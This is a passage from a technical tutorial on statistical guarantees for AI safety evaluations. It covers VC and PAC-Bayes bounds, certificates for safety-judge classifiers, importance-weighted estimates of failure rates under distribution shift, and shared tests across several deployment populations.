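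So R − R̂ is the average, over all levels t, of the gap between the risk and the empirical risk for a pass/fail loss, where a reply fails if it scores above t. For each t, this pass/fail class has VC dimension at most the pseudo-dimension d, because using the same threshold t for every item is a special case of the definition of pseudo-dimension. *Neural network approximation and estimation of classifiers with classification boundary in a Barron class* (2020) uses this "layer cake" argument to bound the expected size of the largest gap in the family.

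The symmetrisation proof supplies the constants. At each level, the second sample and the coin flips show that the expected value of the largest gap is at most √(2 ln G(2n)/n), and averaging over levels cannot increase it. Replacing one test item changes the largest gap by at most 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality, a generalisation of Hoeffding's, then limits how far the gap can rise above its expected value. With Sauer's lemma for G(2n), every function in the family satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

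R ≤ R̂ + √( 2d ln(2en/d) / n ) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

The last term is the Hoeffding margin for a single function, and the middle term accounts for the added error from choosing among functions. Pseudo-dimension counts patterns with the level held fixed, so a single score has pseudo-dimension 0, but a filter that can set its threshold anywhere on that score has VC dimension 1.

Applied papers usually state the theorem as the number of items needed and leave out the constants. *Provably tuning the ElasticNet across instances* (2022) gives the order of magnitude as (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε² for scores between 0 and 1, and *Tight Bounds for Data-driven Multiple Hyper-parameter Tuning with Structured Loss Function* (2026) gives a version without the factor ln(1/ε). In both versions, ten times the dimension requires roughly ten times as many items, but calculating a limit for a particular test requires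 the constants.

### Rubric weights settled after the test

A team rates every reply on five rubric questions, each from 0 to 1, and defines the harm score as a weighted sum of the ratings, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. After reading the replies, the team decides one question matters more than expected and adjusts the weights. How far can the average harm score on the test now be from the average in the target population?

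The family has pseudo-dimension at most 5. The bound gives a margin of 30 percentage points with 1,000 items and 11 points with 10,000. (Because the weights sum to 1, the pseudo-dimension is in fact at most 4, but this only lowers the margin for 1,000 items to 28 points.) If the average score on 1,000 items is 0.05, the team can claim only that the risk is below 0.35.

For a plain weighted sum, the team can replace this bound with a union bound over the five average ratings. The average of the weighted sum is the weighted sum of those five averages, so if each is within ε of its population value, every weighted average of them is too. The union bound's margin is 4.8 points, less than one point wider than for weights fixed in advance.

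The shortcut fails when the score is not linear in the weights. Suppose the team lets each weight range from 0 to 1 and caps the total at 1, so that one very bad rating can produce the maximum score. The capped score exceeds a threshold below 1 exactly when the uncapped score does, so the pseudo-dimension is still at most 5 and the margins of 30 and 11 points still apply. A cruder count again does better. If the team sets weights in whole percentages, there are 101⁵, or about 10.5 billion, possible weightings, and a union bound over them gives a margin of 11.4 points.

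| Margin at 95% confidence, in percentage points | 1,000 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Weights fixed in advance | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| Union bound over five average ratings (uncapped score, weights sum to 1) | 4.8 | 1.5 |
| Union bound over weights in whole percentages | 11.4 | 3.6 |
| Pseudo-dimension 5 | 30 | 11 |

### All networks of one architecture

The rubric has five adjustable numbers, whereas a language model has billions. If a developer trains the model on the test items, the bound must cover every network with the same architecture, whatever its weights.

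Bartlett and colleagues bounded the VC dimension of this family for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. With W weights in L layers, the VC dimension is at most of order W·L·log W, and some such networks reach order W·L·log(W/L). For a fixed architecture, the pseudo-dimension equals the VC dimension. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) extends the result to transformers, the architecture behind language models, with an upper bound of order L·W·log(TW), where T is the input length, and a nearly matching lower bound. The proof covers "hard" attention, in which each attention head uses only the positions with the highest score. Commercial models blend all positions with a softmax function, which makes the analysis much harder. For softmax attention, *VC Dimension and Expressivity of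 Real-Valued Transformers* (Dooley, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves an upper bound that grows as T⁴ and constructs examples in which the dimension grows in proportion to T.

For a network with 8 billion weights in 32 layers, W·L·log W is about 6 trillion. No safety test has nearly that many items, so the constants and the exact architecture hardly matter. When d exceeds 2n, the family may produce all 2²ⁿ patterns on the two samples. The middle term of the bound is then √(4 ln 2), or 167 percentage points, regardless of the number of items.

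A better proof could not make the bound useful, because the lower bounds come from networks that actually memorise. Bartlett and colleagues arrange the items in a grid and store the answers for each row as the binary digits of a single weight. The first layer selects the weight for the row, and the later layers read off the digit for the column. Such a network is an answer key, like the filter with a list of blocked prompts. Limited precision restricts how many digits a weight can store, but the family of networks is still large. With 16 bits per weight, the 8 billion weights take up 128 billion bits, and a union bound over all settings would need about 18 trillion items for a margin of 5 points.

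### Smaller families and priors

These bounds count every network that the architecture allows, including those that merely memorize the answers to the test items. A bound can instead count only the models that the developer searched. If the developer used the items only to choose among 50 checkpoints, the union bound for 50 models applies, whatever the size of the network. If it adjusted five numbers in an otherwise frozen system, the family is the set of systems those five numbers can produce. The family must not depend on the items, so checkpoints from a training run that used them don't qualify.

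Another response keeps the large family and applies the Occam's razor bound. If p(h) is model h's share of the error probability δ, every model satisfies

R ≤ R̂ + √( (ln(1/p(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

*PAC-Bayes* bounds extend this to systems that pick a model at random each time they are used. The shares p(h) become a prior distribution over models, and the system's distribution, which may depend on the items, is the posterior. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the posterior is from the prior, replaces ln(1/p(h)) and equals it when the posterior puts all its probability on one model. The bound holds for any prior that the developer fixed without using the items, whether or not anyone believes it, and a badly chosen prior only makes the limit higher.

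A natural prior gives higher probability to models with shorter descriptions. A model described in b bits gets a probability of about 2^(−b), which adds about 0.69b to the numerator. This term is too large to give a useful bound for a whole network, but it can be small for a minor adjustment to a network that someone else has already trained.

### Certificates for safety judges

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, apply this idea to models that classify prompts and replies as safe or unsafe. They freeze five Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard safety classifiers, which have 0.6 to 8 billion weights. For each one, they train a small add-on, or adaptor, on labelled examples, round the adaptor's numbers to a few bits each and compress the resulting file. The family consists of all classifiers that such files can produce, and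 the prior gives shorter files more probability.

Their most compact adaptor, LoRA-GT, can have as few as one trainable number per layer. In a model with 32 layers and 2 bits per number, these take up 64 bits, and a shared scaling factor takes another 16. These 80 bits add about 19 percentage points to the square-root bound above with 792 examples, and 1 point with 300,567. The published certificates also count a few further bits, such as a record of which configuration the researchers selected, but they use the exact exponent from Hoeffding's proof, which gives tighter bounds when errors are rare.

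The following table shows results for the 8-billion-weight Qwen3Guard judge with its LoRA-GT adaptor. The certificates use the same examples that trained the adaptor. The last column applies the exact binomial bound to the judge's errors on the separate test sets, which have between 196 and 33,396 examples.

| Dataset | Training examples | Error on test set | Certified limit | Exact limit from test set |
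|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 15.8% | 36.0% | 20.7% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 14.3% | 26.5% | 17.8% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 15.1% | 17.8% | 16.5% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.2% | 16.9% | 16.5% |

A limit of 16.9% is a strong result for a judge that has seen all its labelled data in training, and the VC bounds are much looser. Lamb and colleagues also certify a graded loss, the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the judge's probability and the correct label. For the same judge, the limits on the Brier score are 32.0% on Egida and 13.8% on BeaverTails.

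Still, the separate test sets give lower limits in all four rows with far fewer examples. Lamb and colleagues argue that held-out data is hard to spare when labels are scarce. In their comparison, holding out about 10% of the examples was enough to get a lower limit than the certificate's on the two small datasets, and about 1% was enough on Aegis. The certificates are therefore most useful to developers who have already trained on all their examples and cannot get new ones.

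The short description also reduces accuracy. On Egida, the judge made errors on 15.8% of the test examples, compared with 9.7% for the same judge with an ordinary adaptor. This comparison somewhat favors the ordinary adaptor, because the paper reports the version with the lowest test error. But ordinary adaptors are so long that their certified limit was 100% in every experiment. On BeaverTails they took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits, too many for a useful limit even with 300,000 examples.

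The certificate limits the judge's errors, not the harm done by the assistant the judge monitors. The BeaverTails judge's error rate is too high for it to be used to certify that harm is rare. If the judge flagged 10 of an assistant's 1,000 replies, the exact upper limit on the rate of flagged replies would be 1.7%. Harmful replies that the judge misses could add up to 16.9 percentage points, so the upper limit on the rate of harmful replies would be 18.6%. The confidence level for this total is 90% because both limits have to hold.

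Even that sum assumes that the assistant's conversations come from the same distribution as the judge's examples. Lamb and colleagues require the prompt-reply pairs to be drawn independently from the distribution on which the judge will be used, so the model that writes the replies, its sampling settings, its system prompt and the mix of prompts must all stay the same. The distribution may include attacks. Egida consists of attacks, but the certificate for Egida covers replies from a fixed mixture of ten models, not from any one of them alone. The BeaverTails replies all come from Alpaca-7B. The frozen classifier must also not have been trained on the examples, and Lamb and colleagues say only that they are not aware of any such overlap.

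If any of these conditions changes, they recommend recomputing the certificate on a labelled sample from the new distribution. But the judge is fixed by then, so the new sample is an ordinary test of a single model, and the exact binomial bound applies with no correction for the length of the adaptor.

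## Weighted losses and the variance condition

When the test items come from the wrong distribution, the cleanest remedy is a fresh sample from P, but that can be expensive or impossible to get. Evaluators often have a large set of items from some other distribution Q and know how Q differs from P. For example, red-teamers may have collected far more risky requests than users send, or the test may contain too few long conversations. Evaluators can then correct for the difference by multiplying the loss on each item by an *importance weight*:

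w(x) = P(x) / Q(x)

The weight is above 1 for situations that Q produces too rarely and below 1 for those it produces too often. The weighted empirical risk is the average of the weighted losses:

R̂_w = (w(x₁)ℓ₁ + w(x₂)ℓ₂ + … + w(xₙ)ℓₙ) / n

The possible gap between R̂_w and R depends mainly on how unequal the weights are. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010) worked out this dependence in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, including for unbounded weights.

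### The mean and variance of the weights

The weighted average is unbiased because Q cancels. With r(x) for the probability that the model fails on item x,

E_Q[wℓ] = Σ Q(x) · (P(x)/Q(x)) · r(x) = Σ P(x) · r(x) = R

This requires Q(x) to be positive wherever P(x) is positive. In practice, evaluators know P and Q only as shares of broad categories, so they give every item in a category the same weight. They also have to assume that the test items in each category are a random sample of what users send in that category.

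An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one test. To see how much the weights themselves vary, take a model that fails on everything, so that ℓ is always 1. The identity above then shows that the average weight under Q is 1. The average squared weight is

d2 = Σ Q(x) · (P(x)/Q(x))² = Σ P(x)² / Q(x)

and the variance of the weights is therefore d2 − 1. If P and Q are the same, every weight is 1 and d2 is 1. The base-2 logarithm of d2 is the *Rényi divergence* of order 2, one of a family of measures of how far P is from Q. At the other end of this family is the logarithm of the largest weight, M.

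If failures are rare and equally likely in every category, the variance of a weighted loss is about d2 times that of an unweighted one, so n weighted items are about as informative as n/d2 items drawn directly from P. The quantity n/d2 is the *effective sample size*.

### Case A: too many risky requests

Suppose risky requests make up 1% of P and half of Q. Each risky item has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each ordinary item has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. Then d2 is 1.96, and 1,000 items have an effective sample size of 510.

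That figure can be badly misleading, because precision depends on the second moment of the weighted loss, E_Q[w²ℓ²], and not on that of the weights alone. Suppose the model fails on 10% of risky requests and never on ordinary ones, so its risk is 0.1%. Every failure then has a weight of 0.02. The standard error of the weighted estimate is 0.014 percentage points, compared with 0.100 for 1,000 items drawn from P. A sample from P would need about 53,000 items to match the weighted estimate's precision.

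The advantage disappears if the model also fails on one ordinary request in a thousand, because those failures have a weight of 1.98 and both methods then have a standard error of 0.14 points. Oversampling risky requests gives a precise estimate only if nearly all the failures are among the risky requests, and a team that assumes this from the start may have few ordinary items to check it with.

### Case B: too few long conversations

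Now suppose long conversations make up 10% of P but only 0.1% of Q. A long conversation has a weight of 100, and a short one has a weight of 0.90. This makes d2 about 10.8, so 1,000 items have an effective sample size of about 93. A test of 1,000 items contains one long conversation on average, and 37% of such tests contain none.

Suppose the model fails in 20% of long conversations and never in short ones, so its risk is 2%. In 82% of tests, no long conversation fails and the weighted estimate is zero. Most of the other tests have one failure, which adds 100/1,000 to the average and makes the estimate 10%. The estimates average 2% over many tests, but no single test can give an estimate between zero and 10%.

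Evaluators sometimes check for this problem by estimating the effective sample size from the weights in their sample, as (Σw)²/Σw². When the sample has no long conversations, all its weights are equal and the formula gives 1,000. The check therefore fails to detect the problem when the test has no information about long conversations. Evaluators should instead calculate d2 from the known shares of P and Q.

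### Bounds for weights with a maximum

If no weight exceeds M, the weighted losses lie between 0 and M, and Hoeffding's inequality applies after rescaling. For one model fixed in advance, the margin is M times as wide as before:

R ≤ R̂_w + M · √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

With 1,000 items and 95% confidence, this is 7.7 percentage points in Case A and 387 in Case B, where it is useless.

Bernstein's inequality replaces most of the dependence on M by a dependence on the variance. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri bound the second moment of the weighted loss by d2, which is valid because a loss never exceeds 1, and obtain

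R ≤ R̂_w + 2M ln(1/δ) / 3n + √( 2 · d2 · ln(1/δ) / n )

Here M appears only in a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The margin in Case B falls to 45 points. In Case A it rises to 11 points, because d2 is larger than M²/4, the largest possible variance of a quantity between 0 and M.

The same paper gives other bounds on the second moment, which use Rényi divergences of higher order and become smaller when the risk is small. The last of them follows from wℓ being at most M. The square of wℓ is then at most M·wℓ, so the second moment is at most M·R. With this bound in Bernstein's inequality, the limit after a test with no failures is 1.9% in Case A and 96% in Case B, because M is so large in Case B.

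No analysis can remove the dependence on d2 altogether. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri prove that if the class includes a model that fails on everything, then with some fixed positive probability the gap between risk and weighted empirical risk for some model is at least

√( (d2 − 1) / 4n )

This requires n to be at least M²/(d2 − 1). The gap is 1.5 points in Case A and about 5 in Case B, where the theorem needs 1,020 items. The probability that the proof guarantees is well under 1%, so the result doesn't contradict any 95% limit. But it does show that the number of items must grow in proportion to d2 − 1 to keep the gap the same. The gap arises because, for the model that always fails, the weighted estimate is the average of the weights, which is 1 only in expectation.

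Evaluators can also avoid weighted losses by *rejection sampling*, a method that John von Neumann published in 1951. They keep each item with probability w(x)/M and discard the rest. The items they keep are an independent random sample from P, so every bound for unweighted losses applies to them. However, they keep only one item in M on average. In Case A, they keep all the ordinary items and about 1% of the risky ones, for a total of roughly 505. If the model fails on none of them, the exact binomial limit is 0.59%, lower than any of the limits above. In Case B, they keep only about ten items, and the limit is 26%.

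### Weights without a maximum

Weights that depend on a continuous feature, such as the length of a conversation, often have no maximum even when P and Q are very similar. Shalizi's notes on the paper use two normal distributions with variance 1 and means 0.05 apart. The ratio of their densities grows without limit in one tail, so M is infinite. But d2 is only 1.0025, because items with huge weights are extremely rare under both distributions.

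For such cases Cortes, Mansour and Mohri prove a uniform bound that needs only a finite d2 and weights that are never zero. If the losses of the models in a class have pseudo-dimension p, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class satisfies

R ≤ R̂_w + 2^(5/4) · √d2 · ( (p ln(2en/p) + ln(4/δ)) / n )^(3/8)

Case A has bounded weights, but it illustrates the size of the margin. With p = 1, the margin is 65 percentage points for 1,000 items and 13 for 100,000. In Case B, it is 153 and 31 points. With an exponent of 3/8, evaluators need about 6.3 times as many items to halve the margin, compared with four times as many for a margin proportional to 1/√n.

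The proof applies the relative deviation bound for pass/fail losses to the weighted loss one level at a time. L denotes the weighted loss wℓ, and V denotes the square root of its second moment, which is at most √d2.

Step 1 is to split the loss into levels, as we did for graded scores, except that the levels t now run from 0 to infinity.

**Step 2** bounds the gap between Pr(L > t) and the share of test items with L > t, at every level t. For each t, "L > t" is a pass/fail loss, so the relative deviation bound applies. The gap is at most ε√Pr(L > t) for all models and all levels at once, except on an event whose probability is limited by that bound.

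**Step 3: add up the gaps.** The obvious move is to integrate ε√Pr(L > t) over all t. But a finite second moment only makes the integral of 2t·Pr(L > t) finite, and the integral of the square root can still be infinite. The proof therefore cuts the range at two levels, V/2 and V/(2ε). Below the lower cut, the probability is at most 1, so the gaps add up to at most about εV/2. Between the cuts, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the integral of the square root by V times √(½ ln(1/ε)). Above the upper cut, the proof drops the empirical share and uses Pr(L > t) itself, whose integral is at most V²/(2t) from any level t upwards, and so at most εV from the upper cut. Combining these pieces carefully gives

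R − R̂_w ≤ V · ε · ( ½ + √(1 + ½ ln(1/ε)) )

So far, the margin is larger than the one for bounded losses only by a logarithmic factor. The exponent of 3/8 comes from the last step of the 2010 proof, which replaces a very similar expression with a simpler one. For ε between 0 and 1, ε√(1 + ½ ln(1/ε)) is at most ε^(3/4), and no exponent above 3/4 works over the whole interval. Since ε shrinks like n^(−1/2), the simplified margin shrinks like n^(−3/8).

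In their 2013 paper on relative deviation, Cortes and colleagues keep the logarithm. With the same number of patterns, their version gives a margin in Case A of 58 points for 1,000 items and 8.1 for 100,000. If a moment above the second is also finite, the logarithm disappears, and with a finite fourth moment the margins are 45 and 5.3 points. Vapnik had stated one-sided bounds of this kind in 1998, but Cortes and colleagues conclude that his proofs are incorrect and give new ones. The simpler formula remains in use. For example, *Robust Fast Adaptation from Adversarially Explicit Task Distribution Generation* (2024) adopts it for training tasks that an adversarial generator produces.

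### Weights and pseudo-dimension

The bound uses the pseudo-dimension of the unweighted losses, although the proof deals with weighted ones. This is valid if all models share the same positive weights, because the two pseudo-dimensions are then equal. Suppose the weighted losses shatter some items, with threshold yᵢ for item xᵢ. A weighted loss w(xᵢ)ℓ exceeds yᵢ exactly when ℓ exceeds yᵢ/w(xᵢ), so the unweighted losses shatter the same items with thresholds yᵢ/w(xᵢ). The converse follows in the same way.

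The argument fails if the weights differ between models. Suppose a developer plans to offer different versions of an assistant to different customers and weights each version's results by the expected mix of requests about health, law and finance. Each topic makes up a third of the test. Suppose also that every version fails on every item, so the unweighted losses are all 1 and have pseudo-dimension 0. A version with a share a of health requests and b of law requests has weighted losses of 3a on a health item and 3b on a law item. With both thresholds at 0.9, shares (a, b) of (0.4, 0.4) put both items above the threshold, (0.4, 0.2) only the health item, (0.2, 0.4) only the law item, and (0.2, 0.2) neither. The weighted losses therefore shatter two items, so their pseudo-dimension is at least 2, and it can be higher with more topics.

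The choice of p must account for all levels t, because Step 2 covers them at once. Even one model, whose losses have pseudo-dimension 0, can produce 2n + 1 pass/fail patterns on 2n items as t varies. Setting p = 1 allows for these patterns, so the figures for Cases A and B are valid for a single model. For a larger class, the safe choice for p is the VC dimension of the pass/fail losses "L > t" as both the model and t vary, which can exceed the pseudo-dimension.

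### A simulation with normal distributions

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri ran a simulation in two dimensions to show what happens when d2 is infinite. P was an equal mixture of two normal distributions centred at (0, 0) and (0, 2), and Q was an equal mixture of two centred at (0, 0) and (2, 0). Points inside the unit circle had positive labels and all others had negative ones. The learner considered only lines tangent to the circle and picked the one with the lowest weighted error on a sample from Q. The researchers repeated this 40 times for each sample size, up to 5,000 points.

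When the standard deviation of Q was 0.75 times that of P, the error fell fairly quickly as the sample grew. When the ratio was 0.3, the error was still close to 50% with 5,000 points and varied greatly between runs. (Two sentences in the paper invert the ratio, but the later analysis makes the direction clear.) For normal distributions, d2 is finite only if the ratio exceeds 1/√2, or about 0.71, so it is finite in the first setting and infinite in the second.

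A narrow Q causes problems even if it has the same centre as P. In another of the paper's examples, both distributions have mean 0, but the standard deviation is 1 for Q and 10 for P. Q occasionally produces an extreme point, and the weight of the most extreme one grows as n^0.99, almost in proportion to n. A few points therefore dominate the average however many items the evaluators collect. A safety test built from typical requests has this problem if users' requests vary much more, and deliberately varying the test items avoids it.

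### Capped weights

A common remedy is to *cap* the weights, replacing w by u = min(w, θ) for some maximum θ. This reduces the variance but adds a bias of E_Q[(w − u)ℓ], which always makes the model look safer than it is. In Case B with a cap of 10, a model that fails in 20% of long conversations and never in short ones has an expected estimate of 0.2%, although its risk is 2%.

The guarantee still holds if the evaluators add the largest possible bias to the limit. Since losses are at most 1, this bias is E_Q[w − u], which they can calculate from the shares of P and Q. In Case B, a cap of 10 adds 9 points of possible bias but reduces Bernstein's margin from 45 points to 9.4, for a total of 18. A cap of 0.9, which gives all items the same weight, adds 9.9 points of possible bias, and Hoeffding's margin is 3.5, for a total of 13. Evaluators can also count every long conversation in P as a failure.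 If none of the short conversations in the test failed, the exact binomial limit for short conversations then gives a total of 10.3%. The guarantee improves as it relies less on the weights, because one long conversation provides almost no evidence about the others.

In the simulation with a ratio of 0.75, capping made no difference until it affected the largest 1% of weights, and then it made the results worse. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri expect capping to help less when large weights are correct than when they come from estimation errors. They had more success with a method that sorts items by weight, divides them into groups and gives each item its group's average weight. This produces the unweighted average if there is only one group and the fully weighted average if every item has its own group. When they chose the number of groups by cross-validation, the error fell faster than with the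 original weights. The paper also gives a bound for any positive replacement weights, with the bias as a separate term.

### Normalised weights

The *normalised* estimate divides the sum of the weighted losses by the sum of the weights instead of by n. It always lies between 0 and 1, and it is exactly 1 for a model that fails on every item, so the error in the lower-bound example disappears. Evaluators can also use it when they know the ratio P/Q only up to a constant factor.

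The normalised estimate is a ratio of two random quantities, so unlike the ordinary weighted average, it is biased. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri bound the difference between normalised and ordinary weights using their theorem for unbounded losses, but in Case A this gives an uninformative 65 points. The variance of the weights gives a better idea of how large the difference is. In a test of 1,000 items, the average weight has a standard deviation of 0.03 in Case A and 0.10 in Case B, so the two estimates usually differ by a few percent of their value in Case A and about 10% in Case B. Evaluators can calculate both from the same data, so if they want a guaranteed limit, they can compute it from the ordinary weighted average and report the normalised estimate next to it.

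Normalising cannot correct for data the test lacks. In a Case B test without long conversations, the normalised estimate is the failure rate in short conversations, even though it is presented as an estimate for all of P.

### Estimated weights

The bounds so far assume evaluators know the weights. Shares of Q may be on record, but evaluators usually have to estimate shares of P from user traffic. One method is to sort requests into categories with a classifier, then correct for the classifier's mistakes.

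Suppose a classifier flags 95% of risky requests and 2% of ordinary ones. If 1% of users' requests are risky, the classifier flags 2.93% of the traffic, and solving

0.0293 = 0.95s + 0.02(1 − s)

gives the correct share s = 1%. But suppose the evaluators measured the classifier's false alarms on 500 ordinary requests and found a rate of 2.5% instead of 2%, an error of less than one standard error. They would then estimate s as 0.46%. For a model that fails on 10% of risky requests only, the estimated risk would be less than half the true one. A measured false-alarm rate of 3% would even give a negative share. More test items would not help, since the error is in the weights.

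Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, analysed this method for training classifiers, assuming that only the category shares differ between the two populations. They shrink the estimated weights towards 1, so that ŵ = 1 + λ(w̃ − 1), where w̃ is the first estimate and λ lies between 0 and 1. Their bound has three parts. The first is the usual sampling error, which depends on d2 and the largest weight. The second grows with 1 − λ and covers the shift that shrinking leaves uncorrected. The third grows with λ and covers errors in the estimated weights. This third part falls only if the evaluators have enough data from both populations, and it is larger if the classifier confuses the categories. In experiments on image datasets with few examples from the target population, partial weighting improved accuracy by at least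 10% over both full weighting and none.

The evaluators should estimate the weights from data other than the test items, so that the weights are fixed in advance. The bias is then E_Q[(ŵ − w)ℓ]. With two categories and known shares for Q, an error of e in a share of P changes the expected estimate by at most e. The evaluators can therefore put a confidence limit on the share and add the possible error to the limit on the risk, splitting δ between the two limits. An error of half a percentage point matters little for a claim that the risk is below 10%, but it rules out a claim that it is below 0.1%.

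If evaluators must estimate Q, small probabilities also magnify their estimation errors. *Generalization Bounds and Representation Learning for Estimation of Potential Outcomes* (Johansson, Shalit and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem for medical records, where researchers have to estimate each patient's chance of getting a treatment. A wrong model of these chances causes bias, a small sample causes variance, and dividing by a number near zero magnifies both. In Case B, an evaluator who estimates Q's share of long conversations at 0.05% instead of 0.1% doubles the weight of those conversations to 200.

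### Sharper bounds since 2024

Much of the recent progress comes from *off-policy evaluation*, which uses logs from one decision rule, such as a system that chooses advertisements, to predict how another would perform. Each logged reward is multiplied by a weight, which is the new rule's probability of choosing the logged action divided by the old rule's. *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning* (Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues, 2024) replaces each weighted reward z with ln(1 + λz)/λ. This is close to z when z is small but grows much more slowly than z when z is large, so it works like a gradual cap.

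Their bound gives a guaranteed minimum for the reward. Evaluators who want an upper limit on failures should therefore apply it to safe replies. Let s be 1 for a safe reply and 0 for a failure, and let S = 1 − R be the rate of safe replies under P. A short argument leads to the same inequality. For any λ > 0, the factor 1 + λws has mean 1 + λS, so the product of the n independent factors has mean (1 + λS)ⁿ. By Markov's inequality, the product exceeds this mean by a factor of 1/δ or more with probability at most δ. Taking logarithms and solving for S gives

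S ≥ ( exp( (1/n) Σ ln(1 + λwᵢsᵢ) − ln(1/δ)/n ) − 1 ) / λ

The bound requires no maximum weight and no value for d2, but the evaluators must choose λ before they see the results. In a Case B test with one long conversation and no failures, the bound with λ = 1 gives an upper limit of 9.7% on the risk. Without the long conversation, the limit is 10.5%. Both are close to the 10.3% that comes from counting all long conversations as failures, but with this bound the evaluators don't have to decide which items to discount. The bound helps less in Case A because it has to allow for the variation in the weights of the safe replies. With λ = 0.08, the limit there after a test with no failures is 7.6%.

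Sakhi and colleagues also prove that with a suitable λ, the error of the smoothed estimate is at most

2 · √( E_Q[w²ℓ²] · ln(2/δ) / n )

for one fixed model. This has the full 1/√n rate with only a finite second moment. If evaluators know nothing about the losses and use d2 for the second moment, the margin is 17 points in Case A and 40 in Case B.

For weights with a maximum, the product argument also works directly on failures. The factors 1 − λwℓ have mean 1 − λR and cannot be negative if λ is at most 1/M. The same steps give

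R ≤ ( 1 − (δ · Π(1 − λwᵢℓᵢ))^(1/n) ) / λ

where Π stands for the product over all items. After a test with no failures and with λ = 1/M, the limit is M(1 − δ^(1/n)), which is M times the exact binomial limit for unweighted items. In Case A this is 0.59%.

The table compares upper limits at 95% confidence for one model with no failures on 1,000 items. Half the items are risky in Case A, and one item is a long conversation in Case B.

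| Method | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem for unbounded weights, p = 1 | 65% | over 100% |
| Bernstein, second moment at most d2 | 11% | 45% |
| Hoeffding | 7.7% | over 100% |
| Logarithmic smoothing of safe replies | 7.6% | 9.7% |
| Bernstein, second moment at most M·R | 1.9% | 96% |
| Product bound on failures | 0.59% | 30% |
| Rejection sampling and exact binomial | 0.59% | 26% |
| Every long conversation counted as a failure | – | 10.3% |

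The product bound also shows that a small standard error does not guarantee that the true failure rate is close to the estimate. Suppose that in Case A the model fails on 50 of the 500 risky items and on no ordinary one. The estimate is 0.1% with a standard error of 0.014 points, but the upper limit is 0.69%. A plain sample of 1,000 items from P with one failure gives the same estimate and a smaller upper limit, 0.47%. The weighted test's limit is higher because it has only 500 ordinary items, and finding no failures among them cannot rule out a failure rate of half a percent on the requests that make up 99% of use.

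Other recent bounds cover whole families of models. *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments* (2024) gives PAC-Bayes bounds and notes that the second moment is the lowest moment that allows a rate of 1/√n, but that it can be much larger than the variance. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) derives a single PAC-Bayes bound for many ways of reducing large weights, including capping and exponential smoothing, which raises the probability in the denominator to a power below 1. Exponential smoothing did substantially better than capping in earlier experiments, but each method used its own learning objective, so the cause of the gain was unclear.

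Høgsgaard and Paudice (2025), in *Uniform Mean Estimation for Heavy-Tailed Distributions via Median-of-Means*, change the estimate by dividing the items into batches, averaging each batch and taking the median of the averages. A few enormous weights can then spoil only a few batches. Their uniform bound reaches the 1/√n rate when the second moment is finite, and its proof uses two imaginary samples instead of one. The result is purely theoretical for now because its constants are so large. For a margin of 10 points in Case A, the theorem requires at least 7,002 batches of about 10 million items each.

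A developer with a short list of versions can use the union bound instead. With 50 versions, δ/50 replaces δ in the product bound, and any version with no failures on Case A's 1,000 items has a limit of 1.4%.

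## Several deployment populations and worst-case claims

A developer may sell one assistant to schools, hospitals and law firms. A low average risk over all customers can hide a high risk in one of them, so the developer wants a limit on the risk in every group. Each of the K target populations, P₁ to P_K, has its own risk, and Wu and colleagues call the list of these risks the *risk profile*. The evaluators could draw a separate sample from each population, or they could draw one sample from a single distribution Q and weight it for each population k by P_k(x)/Q(x). With a shared sample, the model answers each item only once. Wu and colleagues work out how many items a shared sample needs if the evaluators know all K populations.

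### The chi-squared radius

For a single population, the margin of a weighted estimate depends on d2, the average squared weight. A Q that suits schools may give hospitals a large d2, so the evaluators look for the Q whose worst d2 is lowest. The *chi-squared radius* measures how well the best Q does:

V = min over Q of max over k of ( d2(P_k, Q) − 1 )

The quantity in brackets is the chi-squared divergence of P_k from Q. If the populations are identical, V is 0. An equal mixture of the populations gives every situation at least 1/K of its probability under P_k, so no weight exceeds K and V is at most K − 1. V equals K − 1 when no two populations share any situations.

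Suppose that 90% of the traffic from schools, hospitals and law firms is the same mix of emails and summaries. The other 10% is specific to each group: homework, patient notes or contracts. If Q gives a share c to the common traffic and splits the rest equally, every population has

d2 = 0.9²/c + 3 · 0.1²/(1 − c)

This is lowest at c = 0.84, where d2 is 1.15 and V is 0.15. The same calculation for K populations, each with a common share a and a specific share b = 1 − a, gives

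1 + V = (a + b√K)²

The table shows this value, which is roughly how many times larger a shared test must be than a test for one population. Separate samples for K populations would require K times as many test items as a sample for one.

| Populations | Nothing in common | 50% in common | 90% in common | 99% in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.9 | 1.15 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 10 | 4.3 | 1.5 | 1.04 |
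| 100 | 100 | 30 | 3.6 | 1.2 |

### Medians of block averages

The protocol of Wu and colleagues has four steps:

1. Draw n items independently from the best Q, or one close to it, and record the model's losses.
2. For each population, multiply every loss by that population's weight.
3. Divide the items into B blocks of equal size, average the weighted losses in each block, and take the median of these averages as the estimate of R_k.
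4. Allow each population an error probability of δ/K, so that by the union bound all K estimates are within ε of the true risks with probability at least 1 − δ.

The variance of a weighted loss is at most 1 + V. By Chebyshev's inequality, the average of a block of s items is therefore off by more than ε with probability at most (1 + V)/(sε²), which is one eighth if s is 8(1 + V)/ε². The median can be off by more than ε only if at least half the blocks are, and the probability of that falls exponentially as B grows. A number of blocks of order ln(K/δ) is enough, and the total number of items is of order

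(1 + V) · ln(K/δ) / ε²

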